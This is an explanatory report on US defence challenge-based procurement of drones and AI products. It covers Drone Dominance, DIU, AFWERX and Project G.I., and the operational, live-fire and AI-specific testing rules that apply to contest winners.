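# Safety and Testing Requirements in Challenge-Based Defence AI Procurement

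## What challenge-based defence buying is and how weapons are normally tested

In challenge-based procurement, a public body posts a problem, firms compete with working products, and the best receive prizes, grants or orders. Defence ministries increasingly use it for drones, autonomy software and other products that contain artificial intelligence (AI), where much of the new technology comes from commercial firms. A traditional weapons programme instead starts with requirements written by military staff. A contractor then designs a product to meet them, and testers check it in stages over many years.

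The F-35 fighter went through the traditional testing process. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2001. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the US Department of Defense office that oversees realistic trials, reports that it approved the test plan in March 2013 and that the trials under that plan ended in September 2023. The trials had begun in 2018, according to Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024). The F-35 was approved for full-rate production in March 2024, nearly 23 years after the contract award, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last*.

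By comparison, Drone Dominance is a Pentagon contest for one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike. "We are not buying drones based on paper requirements," officials wrote on the contest's website. The Pentagon published its call to industry for the first round on 17 December 2025. In February, military operators at Fort Benning, Georgia, began two weeks of trials with drones from 25 companies (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon posted the ranking on 6 March, 79 days after the call. Eleven firms won orders, and officials planned to buy 30,000 drones for about $150 million, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

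The comparison is uneven because those drones cost about $5,000 each, and nobody expects a throwaway weapon to need as much testing as a crewed fighter that will fly for decades. But slow delivery is common among major programmes. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that they take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

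### Rewards and the contracts behind them

Sponsors of defence contests use three kinds of reward. A cash prize pays a firm for what it has already shown, without obliging the sponsor to buy anything further. A milestone grant pays in instalments as the firm completes agreed development steps, so the firm receives money before the product is finished. With a promised order, the winner's reward is a purchase. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee described the reward in the first Drone Dominance round as about $150 million in "prototype delivery orders" for a dozen expected winners.

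The consequences of a wrong judgement depend on the reward. If judges give a cash prize to a poor product, the sponsor loses the prize money, but if they reward it with an order, troops receive the product unless somebody tests it again first.

American officials have several legal instruments for paying these rewards. The simplest is prize authority, under the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. Congress added procurement contracts to the permitted prizes in December 2021. A contest under this law counts as competition under procurement law. As the law stood at the end of 2024, organisers needed approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to award more than $1 million in cash, or any prize worth more than $10 million. A newer text of the U.S. Code adds the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying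 commercial technology, to the officials who may run prize programmes.

DIU's main buying method is the commercial solutions opening, a standing call under which it posts broad problem statements and invites short responses. The current rules are in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026). A firm first sends a brief of about five pages or fifteen slides. DIU then invites some firms to pitch and asks the most promising for a full proposal. Firms have to demonstrate the product during selection only if the problem statement requires it. Otherwise, a firm can win on documents and a pitch, and testing has to happen afterwards.

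The winning firm gets a prototype agreement, which lawyers call an "other transaction" and which is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines a prototype project broadly, from a proof of concept to a pilot of commercial technology. The law's most important provision for testing lets officials award a follow-on production contract without another competition if the Pentagon chose the firm competitively and the firm successfully completes the prototype.

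Much therefore depends on the meaning of "successfully completes". Under the Defense Innovation Unit's rules, the programme manager and the agreements officer decide in writing whether a project has done so. It is enough for them to find that the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the success metrics in the agreement, or produced a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies production. None of these findings requires a trial by ordinary troops or a judge from outside the project, although officials can write such a trial into the metrics.

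Small-business research awards are the remaining instrument. Congress created the main programme in 1982. Large federal research agencies must set aside 3.2% of their external research budgets for it. Firms usually begin with a small feasibility award (Phase I), then move to a larger one for a prototype (Phase II). The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes how the awards' legal authority expired in autumn 2025 and returned on 13 April 2026. The renewal also created "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already held a Phase II award and can match the money dollar for dollar. For a Pentagon award, a senior acquisition official must also commit to putting the product into the budget plan.

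### DIU, AFWERX and iDEX

Most of the cases that follow come from three organisations. One is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Secretary of Defense set up near Silicon Valley in April 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces quickly. It made 450 prototype awards in fiscal years 2016 to 2023 and reported that 51% of completed prototypes went on to production, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). That percentage shows how often the Pentagon bought the product but does not measure how well it worked in service.

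The US Air Force founded AFWERX in 2017 to connect its units with start-ups and other small firms. AFWERX relies heavily on small-business research awards, so it typically pays for development before there is a finished product to compare with competing products.

India's prime minister launched Innovations for Defence Excellence, or iDEX, in 2018. It posts challenges for Indian start-ups, small companies and individual inventors, and supports the winners mainly through grants paid as they reach milestones. Its website lists 21 challenges in AI and machine learning.

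### How weapons are normally tested

Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing during design to find faults and check that a product meets its specification. They control the conditions and fit the product with instruments, so when something breaks they can usually find out why. If a drone crashes on a cold morning, for example, they can chill its battery in a chamber and watch the voltage fall. They are much less likely to discover problems soldiers would have using the product, such as being unable to fit the battery when tired and wearing gloves.

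In operational testing, ordinary military users try the product in realistic conditions. Government testers traditionally do this with early production units, before full-rate production, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The tests reveal faults in how a machine interacts with people, weather, tactics and other equipment. The Drone Dominance trials borrowed from this approach. Troops flew the drones, and their opinions on usability counted towards the score, so a powerful drone could rank below a weaker one that was easier to fly, as DefenseScoop noted. Operational trials are expensive, though, and testers can rarely run enough of them to catch a fault that appears once in a thousand flights.

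GAO lists live-fire testing separately. In these trials, government testers measure how well a combat-ready system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do.

System safety is more like analysis than a trial. Engineers list the ways a product could injure its users or bystanders, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and change the design to reduce the danger. A named official then accepts the remaining risk. A drone could hit its target in every contest flight and still have a fuze that a stray radio signal can arm in the storage crate. The flights would not reveal this fault because they don't test the fuze in storage.

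In red-teaming, testers act as an adversary and try to make the system fail by jamming its radio link, breaking into its software or feeding its cameras misleading images. They look for the worst conditions, whereas ordinary trials sample the ones planners expect. A single successful attack may expose a weakness that hundreds of normal flights would miss, but red-teaming cannot be used to estimate how often the product fails in everyday use.

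For major programmes, officials outside the programme office oversee much of this work. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational and live-fire testing and must approve the operational test plans. GAO has found that staff cuts since May 2025 have reduced the depth and breadth of oversight DOT&E can provide.

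In the traditional system, weapons sometimes enter production or service before testing is finished. Lockheed Martin delivered F-35s for years before their operational tests ended. The Navy's MQ-25, a carrier-based drone, won approval to start production in May 2026. Its managers expect to finish developmental testing in early 2028 and cyber testing that October, according to GAO. The Navy also had 11 of its newest MQ-4C Triton surveillance drones deployed in early 2026, while their operational testing continued. The Pentagon's inspector general had found in September 2025 that the Navy was deploying Tritons with unresolved technical problems.

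It is also unclear whether testing is what slows these programmes. Programme officials often blame delays on problems found in tests. GAO argues in its report on testing that the problems usually start earlier, with optimistic plans that the tests then expose. That seems right, since a fault exists whether or not anyone tests for it. But GAO also criticises the traditional approach for reacting too late to help designers. It wants testers involved from the start and trials run in short, repeated cycles, which supports moving tests earlier but not dropping them.

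### Evaluation depth

Two organisers can both say that they "tested" a drone and mean very different amounts of work. Evaluation depth is a way of comparing them, and it has four parts:

- *Conditions*: how many different settings the test covers, such as weather, terrain, targets, distances and enemy interference.
- *Repetitions*: how many times testers repeat each trial under the same conditions.
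- *Kinds of failure*: what the testers look for. A missed target is one kind. Others are unsafe arming, a lost radio link, a software break-in and an attack on the wrong object.
- *Independence of the judge*: how far the people who score the test are free of any stake in the result.

In the first Drone Dominance round, the teams flew roughly 800 sorties across four mission profiles, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Spread evenly over 25 companies, that is 32 flights each, or eight per profile. The testing was partly independent. Soldiers, rather than the vendors, designed the missions and flew the drones, but DIU helps to run both the contest and the purchasing programme it serves.

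A thousand flights over one sunny range would give an excellent estimate of performance there but almost no information about performance in fog or under jamming. The number of combinations also grows quickly as conditions are added. An organiser who wants three kinds of weather, three distances, day and night, and flights with and without jamming has 36 combinations to test. Ten flights in each would mean 360 per product and 9,000 for 25 products, about eleven times the contest's two-week total. Every organiser has to cut some tests, and a sensible one chooses which by how much harm an undetected fault could do.

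### Why AI is harder to test

The Pentagon plans to field more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). AI makes all four parts of evaluation depth more difficult, most obviously the first two.

Engineers can often test a fixed machine at the extremes and infer how it will behave between them. If a mechanical fuze works at −40°C and at +60°C, it will probably work at 20°C. The same inference is not reliable for a program that has learned to recognise vehicles from example images. Its behaviour depends on its training data, and a change that a person would barely notice, such as snow on a roof or an unfamiliar camouflage net, may cause it to make a mistake. Testers cannot easily tell in advance which changes matter.

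The same system may also act differently in two runs that look identical to an observer, so one successful strike is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Slight differences in light, sensor noise or timing can change its decision, and some programs choose partly at random.

After testing, a supplier can retrain the model or revise the software overnight, so the earlier results apply to a version that no longer exists. Frequent updates are already normal in conventional programmes. The Navy has issued more than 20 software updates for the Triton since 2023, according to GAO. With a learned model, it is harder to show that an update changed only what its developers intended.

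### Competition and deeper testing

The Department of War presents Drone Dominance as part of a wider move to what it calls a "challenge-based acquisition approach", with six-month cycles instead of multi-year ones. Designers and reviewers of such a scheme have to ask whether competition replaces deeper testing, supplements it or crowds it out.

A challenge could replace much of normal testing if side-by-side trials with real users show a buyer most of what matters, particularly when the product is cheap and the next round is only months away. It would supplement deeper testing if organisers used it to narrow a crowded field and then reserved their limited range time and specialists for the few winners. It would crowd out deeper testing if the order followed so quickly, or the challenge used up so much of the money and staff, that nobody did the slower work on safety, hostile interference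 and rare failures. The leaderboard could look the same in all three cases, so a reviewer has to find out what further tests the winners face before troops use them, who judges those tests, and whether a bad result can still stop delivery.

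## Finding out which testing rules apply to a US challenge purchase

No single document lists the testing rules that apply before troops use a product bought through a US defence challenge. A programme manager has to work them out from the type of contract, the acquisition pathway, whether the product is a weapon, whether DOT&E oversees it, and whether its software will change after delivery. Some of these rules are law or binding policy, while others are only advice.

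### Law, binding policy and advice

Acts of Congress bind the whole Pentagon, and officials can waive them only where Congress has allowed it. The Pentagon's own directives, instructions and manuals rank below these acts but also set binding policy under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). Programmes are generally free to ignore guidebooks, frameworks and toolkits, so GAO left them out of its audit of testing rules.

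The general testing instruction is the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), which covers five of the Pentagon's six acquisition pathways. In December 2024, DOT&E replaced the instruction's rules on operational and live-fire testing with the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) (Instruction 5000.98). Air Force testers learned of the change from the Department of the Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025). Instruction 5000.89 still governs developmental testing, and the Pentagon relied on it in February 2026 to issue a manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

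The other main documents remained in place through 2025 and at least the first half of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list with entries up to 28 August 2026, still includes both testing instructions and the instructions for the middle-tier pathway (5000.80) and the software pathway (5000.87). DOT&E's manuals of December 2024 are still in the department's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July. However, the Pentagon amended its overall instruction on pathways on 8 April 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* maintained by DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff.

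These lists may not show all current policy, because the Secretary can also set policy by memorandum. GAO noted that in November 2025 the Secretary ordered officials to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements. An instruction can therefore stay on the list unchanged after officials have been ordered to loosen it. A manager should also check the policy memorandums, which the Pentagon has to publish on the same website.

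### What a prototype agreement exempts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's main rulebook for contracts, and its defence supplement do not govern prototype agreements, because these are not procurement contracts. The buyer therefore does not have to apply the standard cost-accounting rules, most mandatory clauses or the usual procedures for choosing a supplier. But none of these rules covers weapons testing, and the law on prototype agreements contains no exemption from the rules that do.

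Testing duties depend on the product and the pathway used to buy it. Instruction 5000.98 applies to systems that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition system on any pathway, and it makes no exception for any kind of contract.

The exemption can still weaken testing indirectly. Ordinary contracts contain standard clauses on government inspection and rights to technical data, but officials must negotiate equivalent terms in a prototype agreement. These terms are especially important for AI. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), DOT&E's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, testers should use the contract to obtain the developer's training data, trained models and training methods. If the agreement omits these, testers may have only the finished product to study.

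It is also unclear which testing rules apply before a formal programme exists. An office such as DIU can pay for a prototype before an armed service has chosen a pathway for buying it. Instruction 5000.98 also covers "non-standard acquisition systems", but its scope clause gives only missile defence as an example. Officials could reasonably argue that a lone prototype falls outside the instruction, but that argument is much weaker once they order thousands of copies for operational units.

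### Which pathway the purchase follows

The Pentagon divided its acquisition rules into pathways in 2020 so that managers could match the process to the product. Four of these pathways matter for weapons, and a military service may combine several in one purchase. The duties below come from Instruction 5000.98 and are binding.

| Pathway | Typical use | Main operational testing duty |
|---|---|---|
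| Urgent capability | Products that can reach troops in under two years | A test strategy before development, and an assessment after deployment |
| Middle tier | Rapid prototyping or rapid fielding | A test strategy before entry, and an operational demonstration |
| Major capability | Large programmes such as the F-35 | A full initial operational test before full-rate production |
| Software | Products that consist mainly of custom software | An initial operational test before fielding, with testers following each release |

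The test strategy sets out what testers will measure, who will do the work and what it will cost. Managers write it under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), another binding manual.

The middle-tier pathway suits many contest winners because it is open to products that are already close to ready. It can remove years of process, but it still requires a realistic operational demonstration. If the product will move to another pathway, the demonstration need only support a preliminary judgement of how well it works, but if it will go straight into service, testers must plan and run the demonstration as though it were a full initial operational test.

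Testers may still become involved too late under these rules. GAO found that the policies for the middle-tier and major pathways largely omit the practices it recommends, such as involving testers early. Those practices are more common in the policies for urgent and software purchases.

### Weapons and the oversight list

If the product is a weapon, the manager must also consider live-fire testing. The live-fire law covers major systems and large munitions programmes, while the instruction covers any system that can destroy, disable or deceive enemy forces and is critical to Pentagon operations. Testers must fire the weapon at realistic targets, using versions that represent the production model. Only the Secretary of Defense can waive tests of the complete, combat-ready system, and the programme must then offer another way to judge the weapon's lethality. Weapons must also go through safety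 reviews, including the joint weapon safety review if more than one service will use them.

The manager must then check DOT&E's oversight list. Major defence acquisition programmes, which Congress defines mainly by cost, are on it automatically. These programmes cannot move beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported on their operational tests. The $150 million first round of Drone Dominance is far too small to qualify on cost.

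But DOT&E can add smaller purchases if Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in the product, or if the product provides a critical fighting capability. The criteria include important middle-tier programmes and "similar prototyping and fielding activities", so a prominent contest could easily meet them. DOT&E must formally notify the service before adding a programme.

DOT&E must approve the test plan before operational testing of a product on the list can begin. The programme normally submits its final plan at least 30 days before the test, and DOT&E later sends its own report to Congress and Pentagon leaders. Products not on the list must still be tested, but the service's operational test agency plans the trials and reports on them, without an outside assessment by DOT&E.

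### Software that learns or changes

The Pentagon requires software-intensive programmes to use the software pathway. These programmes must deliver a first version within a year of committing funds, and then new capabilities at least once a year. Under Instruction 5000.87, each programme writes a Test Strategy during planning. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, describe it as the plan for testing every capability and feature throughout the software's life.

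Instruction 5000.98 is inconsistent about how much operational testing the software then needs. One passage requires a full initial operational test to support fielding and forbids managers to substitute a lighter "operational assessment". A later passage allows either kind for a software release, depending on how critical the release is to the mission. A manager who wants the lighter test should get the test agency's decision in writing. Practice may also vary. According to the Department of War, DOT&E and the Pentagon's research office have developed a survey on how programmes carry out testing under Instruction 5000.87.

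If the software contains AI, Manual 5000.101 also applies. A reader of Instruction 5000.98 could easily miss this, because the instruction refers testers of AI to "DoDM 5000.97", a manual that is not on the Pentagon's list. Instruction 5000.97 does exist, but it is about digital engineering.

Manual 5000.101 is the most specific binding document on testing military AI. Its main requirements are:

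- *Hidden test data.* Testers must keep a separate set of examples that the developer never sees. It should include unfamiliar cases as well as ones that resemble the training data.
- *Documentation.* The test strategy must include a "model card", which records a model's abilities and limits, and "data cards", which record where its data came from and how people processed it.
- *Attack.* Live-fire testing must include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data.
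- *Monitoring.* The programme must plan how to detect changes in the system or its surroundings that call for another test.

But the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labelled. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. DOT&E promised to add them when test methods mature, but the official list showed no amendment by July 2026. A drone with a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning could therefore fall partly outside the manual, though Instruction 5000.98 would still apply to the drone as a whole.

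Other guidance is advisory. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, for systems that act with little or no human control, that September. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, issued a framework for test strategies and more detailed testing guidance in 2024. These two documents cover performance measures for AI and ways to map the conditions in which a model works. Lugo and Davis still counted both as current in November 2025.

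### An AI programme on paper

In June 2026, Lugo and Davis of Purdue University examined whether these scattered documents make clear what a software programme must do. They followed two invented programmes through the planning phase of the software pathway. One was for an AI system that combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Because both faced the same paperwork, any extra difficulty for the first probably came from the AI.

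The researchers looked at five concerns and rated the support for each. "Explicit" meant a direct instruction, such as a required piece of content or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant relevant guidance that was too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" meant no meaningful guidance. The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, only testing and assurance earned an explicit rating, and the other four concerns were partial:

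- *Training data.* The rules cover data protection and ownership, but planners need not record where training data came from or how good the labels are. The government might later be unable to retrain the model.
- *Cybersecurity and traceability.* Security rules are strong. But no required record links a deployed version to the exact data, model and software behind it, so investigators might be unable to tell a software break-in from poisoned training data.
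- *Updates.* Planners get no standard test for drift, the loss of performance as conditions move away from the training data. They also get no standard trigger for retraining, so staff may treat a major change to the model as a routine software update.
- *Human oversight.* The Pentagon has ethical principles for AI, but no planning document or review has to show that an operator can actually override the system.

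Even the explicit rating for testing is weaker than it sounds. It depends on the AI office's guidance, which a programme can ignore.

Lugo and Davis propose adding a branch for AI to the software pathway, which already has branches for applications and embedded software. The new branch would require an annex on training and test data, a record linking each release to its data and model, and agreed triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and fresh approval. It would also require the plans to include human oversight. This seems a sensible remedy, since most of the content already exists somewhere and the difficulty is finding it.

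The study's ratings need some correction because the documents it assessed include Instruction 5000.89 but not Instruction 5000.98 or Manual 5000.101, which were already in force. Instruction 5000.98 requires the programme manager to set measures and triggers for checking drift, which would probably count as explicit support under the study's own definition. The manual also narrows the gaps on training data and versions. Neither document sets a limit on how far performance may fall before retraining, so that gap remains. The omission supports the researchers' main complaint, because a small programme office could also overlook the most relevant rules if two specialists did.

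The study was also done only on paper. One analyst assigned all the ratings, and the work stopped at the planning phase. It shows where the written rules are thin, but not how often real programmes fail as a result. Lugo and Davis warn that their findings may apply less well to autonomous systems.

### Classifying a contest drone

Suppose the Pentagon holds a contest for one-way attack drones. The winning firm's drone recognises vehicles using a model the firm trained on labelled images, and a soldier approves each strike. The firm receives a prototype agreement and an order for 2,000 drones, which will go straight to two military services. It plans to update the model every month.

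| Question | Answer | Testing duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract? | Prototype agreement | No exemption from testing. Officials must negotiate access to the model and its data | Terms of the agreement |
| Pathway? | Middle tier, for rapid fielding | A test strategy before entry, and a demonstration equal to a full initial operational test | Binding instruction |
| Weapon? | Yes, for two services | Joint weapon safety review, a check against the directive on autonomous weapons, and live-fire testing if the drone is critical to operations | Binding policy |
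| On DOT&E's list? | Not automatically | If DOT&E adds it, approval of the plan before operational testing | Binding instruction |
| AI? | Yes, supervised learning | Hidden test images, model and data cards, and attacks on the model | Binding manual |
| Updates? | Monthly | Drift checks and triggers for new tests | Binding instruction and manual, with guidebooks as advice |

The contest flights might count as the operational demonstration, but only if the organisers plan for it. The drones would have to represent the version that troops will receive, so results from hand-built samples might not count. Trained troops would have to fly them, with the firm's staff doing only the jobs they would do in real operations. Before anyone collects data, the service's test agency would also need to agree how it will decide which results are good enough to use. If DOT&E were overseeing the drone, the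 30 days it usually has to review the final plan would take up more than a third of a 79-day schedule like that of the first Drone Dominance round.

Test images are hard to keep hidden in a contest because firms see the targets when they compete and can train on recordings of them before the next round. If the organiser reuses the same vehicles on the same range, the test will soon measure how well the models have memorised them. The test agency therefore needs to keep a reserve of targets and backgrounds out of the contest and replace any that the firms have seen.

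## How DIU and AFWERX test the products they fund

DIU and AFWERX both pay firms to adapt new technology for military use, but neither has a standard test that every product must pass. DIU's staff decide project by project what a firm must demonstrate. AFWERX mostly pays for development, so much of the testing falls to the firm and to the Air Force unit that wants the product. To judge whether a product was tested enough, a reviewer must read its agreement, its safety paperwork and the rules of any contest it entered.

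### A DIU project from call to production

DIU replaced its 2020 standing call with a revised version in March 2026. Before posting a problem under the call, DIU staff agree it with a military partner, such as an armed service or a regional command, and check that commercial firms could solve it. The partner usually pays for most of the project. GAO found in a 2025 review that partners provided more than 90% of the money for DIU prototypes in fiscal years 2016 to 2023.

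| Stage | Who judges | On what evidence | Compulsory test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Government evaluators, sometimes with outside advisers | About five pages or fifteen slides | No |
| Pitch | The same | A presentation, a rough price and schedule, and the firm's claims over its data | Only if the call asks for a demonstration |
| Proposal | DIU's subject experts | A technical plan, a statement of work and a full price | No |
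| Prototype | The officials running the project | Whatever the agreement requires | Only tests in the agreement |
| Completion | The programme manager and the agreements officer | The project's results | No further test |
| Production | The military customer | The completed prototype | None under DIU's call, but the Pentagon's testing rules apply |

Evaluators judge whether a brief is relevant, original and technically feasible. At the pitch they also weigh the firm's finances, its price and schedule, and any limits it puts on the government's use of its data. Neither list of criteria in DIU's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) includes safety or reliability, although DIU can add criteria to a particular call.

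Evaluators also judge each pitch separately, so a firm can win without anyone trying its product beside a competitor's in the same conditions. In Drone Dominance, by contrast, troops fly all the competing drones on the same missions before the Pentagon places its orders. After the second round, the Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 drones, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

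Testers should look at data rights and the number of prototypes before DIU signs an agreement. A firm's position on data rights at the pitch may be the earliest sign that it will refuse to hand over the training data that DOT&E's manual on AI tells testers to obtain. DIU may buy only as many prototypes as it needs to prove that the product is feasible or to evaluate its military use. Testers often need spares because drop tests and fuze tests can destroy the item, and the limit allows for spares if testers can explain why they need them.

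### Success criteria in the agreement

Every DIU prototype agreement must state the conditions for successful completion. Officials and the firm negotiate these conditions, and the wording largely determines how much testing the product gets.

Suppose DIU is paying for software that recognises vehicles from a drone. If the agreement requires the firm only to "demonstrate vehicle recognition in flight", one successful flight would meet the condition. A stronger condition would require the software to find at least 90% of 200 vehicles the firm has never seen, half of them at night, with the service's own testers counting the results. The agreement could also limit false alarms and require a hazard analysis with the final delivery.

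Even strong conditions may not stop a purchase. A project needs to meet only one of DIU's three grounds for declaring success, so it can miss its metrics and still qualify. Officials can also declare success early and move one part of a project into production while the firm continues work on the rest. For example, they could order an AI drone's airframe while the firm was still correcting the recognition software. This is reasonable if the airframe is useful by itself, but the customer must not mistake approval of the airframe for approval of the whole drone.

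The firm has a strong reason to accept demanding tests before officials declare success. After officials declare success and order production without another competition, the customer may depend on a single supplier and be under pressure to deliver. An official who wants to make a safety test unavoidable should therefore write it into the production contract too, as a condition of delivery.

Agencies have good reason not to fix every measure at the start. Officials on a DIU project to link government and commercial satellite networks told GAO that they could learn from what firms offered because they had not set requirements in advance. The commercial technology was ahead of the Pentagon's, so early metrics might have measured the wrong things. DIU's call allows the government and the firm to change the work by mutual agreement as they learn. A sensible compromise is to fix the safety conditions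 at the start and leave the performance measures open to revision.

DIU published a more detailed procedure for AI in November 2021. Its responsible AI guidelines turned the Pentagon's ethical principles into questions for officials and firms to answer while planning, developing and deploying a prototype, such as what harms it could cause and how to withdraw it if it failed. The 2026 call does not mention the guidelines or require firms to follow them, though DIU's staff may still use them in individual projects.

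### What GAO found in DIU's projects

GAO examined six of DIU's larger projects, which had cost between $3.4 million and $52.2 million by the end of fiscal year 2023. It chose them to cover DIU's different technologies, so they are not a representative sample. They had very different outcomes:

- *Cyber threats.* Three of four prototypes led to production awards from US Cyber Command.
- *Undersea drones.* Two firms completed prototypes in 2019. One won a Navy production contract in 2023, while the other's prototype was still waiting for a buyer.
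- *A more efficient aircraft design.* One of two efforts moved to an Air Force contract for more prototyping.
- *Disruption of satellite navigation.* Officials said that three of four prototypes were active and supplying data to operations in several organisations.

The satellite navigation project is the most relevant to testing, because military users were relying on products that DIU had bought as prototypes. A rule that requires testing only before a production contract might not cover that kind of use.

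DIU reported that 62 prototype agreements across all its work had led to production. Its 51% success rate is based on this figure and, according to GAO's full text, is a share of projects with at least one completed prototype. The 62 agreements are about 14% of all 450 awards, though some of those awards were still under way.

DIU officials told GAO that a prototype may work but not reach production because the customer cannot find long-term funding.

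DIU could not measure much else about its results. GAO found that three of the five performance goals DIU used before August 2023 lacked consistent targets and deadlines. For example, DIU counted the products that reached troops but set a target in only some years, so it could not tell whether the number was high enough. In August 2023 it adopted a broader aim, to fill the Pentagon's most critical gaps, and planned to have new measures by February 2024. It still had none in September 2024. GAO recommended that DIU set goals and collect the information needed to judge whether it met them, and DIU agreed. The old goals with clear targets were about speed, and none of the five covered whether a product was safe or still worked after a year in service.

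One speed goal was to award an agreement within 60 to 90 days. GAO calculated that 85% of awards took longer than 90 days and that the average was about 172 days. Most of that delay comes before prototype testing begins, so testing can hardly be the main cause. A two-week trial of the leading products would add little time to an almost six-month selection process, and the buyer would learn far more from it than from another round of documents.

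### Project G.I.

DIU has tried this approach in Project G.I., a challenge for drones and related equipment that firms could supply almost immediately. It launched the challenge in June 2025 with $20 million in prizes (DIU, 2025). NSIN, a network within DIU, published the rules, which set out three missions: attacks under heavy jamming, faster targeting by small teams, and operations in the Arctic (NSIN, 2025). Firms had to be ready for live trials within three months.

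DIU releases the money in stages. A firm can receive up to $50,000 when DIU selects it for the trials, up to $500,000 when it advances from them, and up to $3 million in the last phase. It may also win a contract to supply military units or develop its prototype further, according to Albon's coverage of the launch in Defense News. In the last phase, operational units train with the drones for longer, and DIU considers their opinions when it awards the remaining prizes. This is a strength of the design because a firm still has money at stake after the first demonstration.

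The first trials took place at Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, in August 2025. Marines spent four days learning to use the drones and six days flying them in combat scenarios (Tompkins, *Marines test drone systems in Defense Innovation Unit challenge*, 2025). ExecutiveGov's *Marine Corps Selects FPV Drone Platforms From 4 Companies* reports eight days of flight demonstrations, so some of the training probably involved flying. The Marines assessed each drone's setup time, weatherproofing, payload and effect on their tactics. They chose drones from four companies and a component from a fifth.

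In January 2026, Marines returned to the same base for three days with equipment from the same five companies. They flew drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video without a radio signal for the enemy to jam. They timed how quickly operators in full combat equipment could set the drones up, and checked whether the cable still worked over water, according to Tompkins's *I MEF Marines evaluate fiber-optic FPV drones during DIU challenge* (2026). The companies' engineers watched and took advice, which helps them improve a product quickly but makes the event part development session and part independent test.

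The trials tested usability well but covered operating conditions and repeat attempts less well. Drones for the Arctic mission have to operate at −40°C, which the trials on the Californian coast could not test. Firms normally had to bring at least three prototypes. Three single-use drones allow only three complete attacks, and a drone that fails half the time would still succeed in all three one time in eight. The Marine Corps's accounts list the criteria but give no hit rates or numbers of flights.

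Cybersecurity and compliance are among the judging criteria from the start, but under the rules DIU verifies them only after a firm has won, before it issues a prototype contract. DIU also promised to obtain a blanket waiver for entries that would otherwise break policy. Maher confirms in *DIU names five winners from inaugural Project G.I. prize challenge* (2025) that the five winners went from the flying trials into a security and supply-chain review. In February 2026, nearly five months after the selection, Tompkins still described these checks as a step to complete before purchase.

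Checking only the winners saves time and money, but a winner may have to replace a banned part. If the part is a radio or a flight controller, the drone that troops receive is not quite the one that the Marines tested. An organiser who postpones these checks should reserve range time to repeat the most important flights after any such change.

The criteria for judging the drones do not list operator safety separately. Companies must sign a waiver that protects the Pentagon and the other participants from liability for accidents, but the waiver does not make accidents less likely.

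### The Blue UAS list

The verification that follows Project G.I. is closely connected to the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) list, a catalogue of drones and components that military units may buy and operate. DIU started the list in 2020, and by November 2025 it contained at least 39 drones and 165 components, according to DIU (2025). In December 2025 DIU handed the list to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which supervises suppliers for the Pentagon and has far more staff than DIU.

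DIU used to combine security checks with flight demonstrations. In an earlier challenge to refresh the Blue UAS List, it held three days of demonstrations in the Californian desert and then sent 23 aircraft and 14 components or software products for security and supply-chain review, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DIU Updates Blue UAS List, Framework With 23 Drones & 14 UAS*.

A firm can now join the Blue List without a contest. It submits a checklist and hires an approved outside assessor, who examines the firm and the product and writes a report, according to Kaneshiro's *DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (2026). The assessor checks compliance with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, which bans certain Chinese and other foreign parts. DIU previously tested the drones itself, which caused delays. DroneLife (2025) expected the new arrangement to speed up approval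 because manufacturers pay for their own assessments. However, this makes the firm under assessment the assessor's customer, so DCMA needs to check some of the reports itself.

DIU also planned in 2025 to let generals, admirals and senior civilian officials certify drones with a checklist, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DIU Outlines Immediate Updates to Blue UAS Lists*. The plan divided the Blue UAS list into two tiers. "Cleared" products have met the basic standard, while "Select" products have also won a competition or found a military sponsor, and have received formal approval to operate. A reviewer may find some evidence from military users for a Select product, but should not expect any for a Cleared one.

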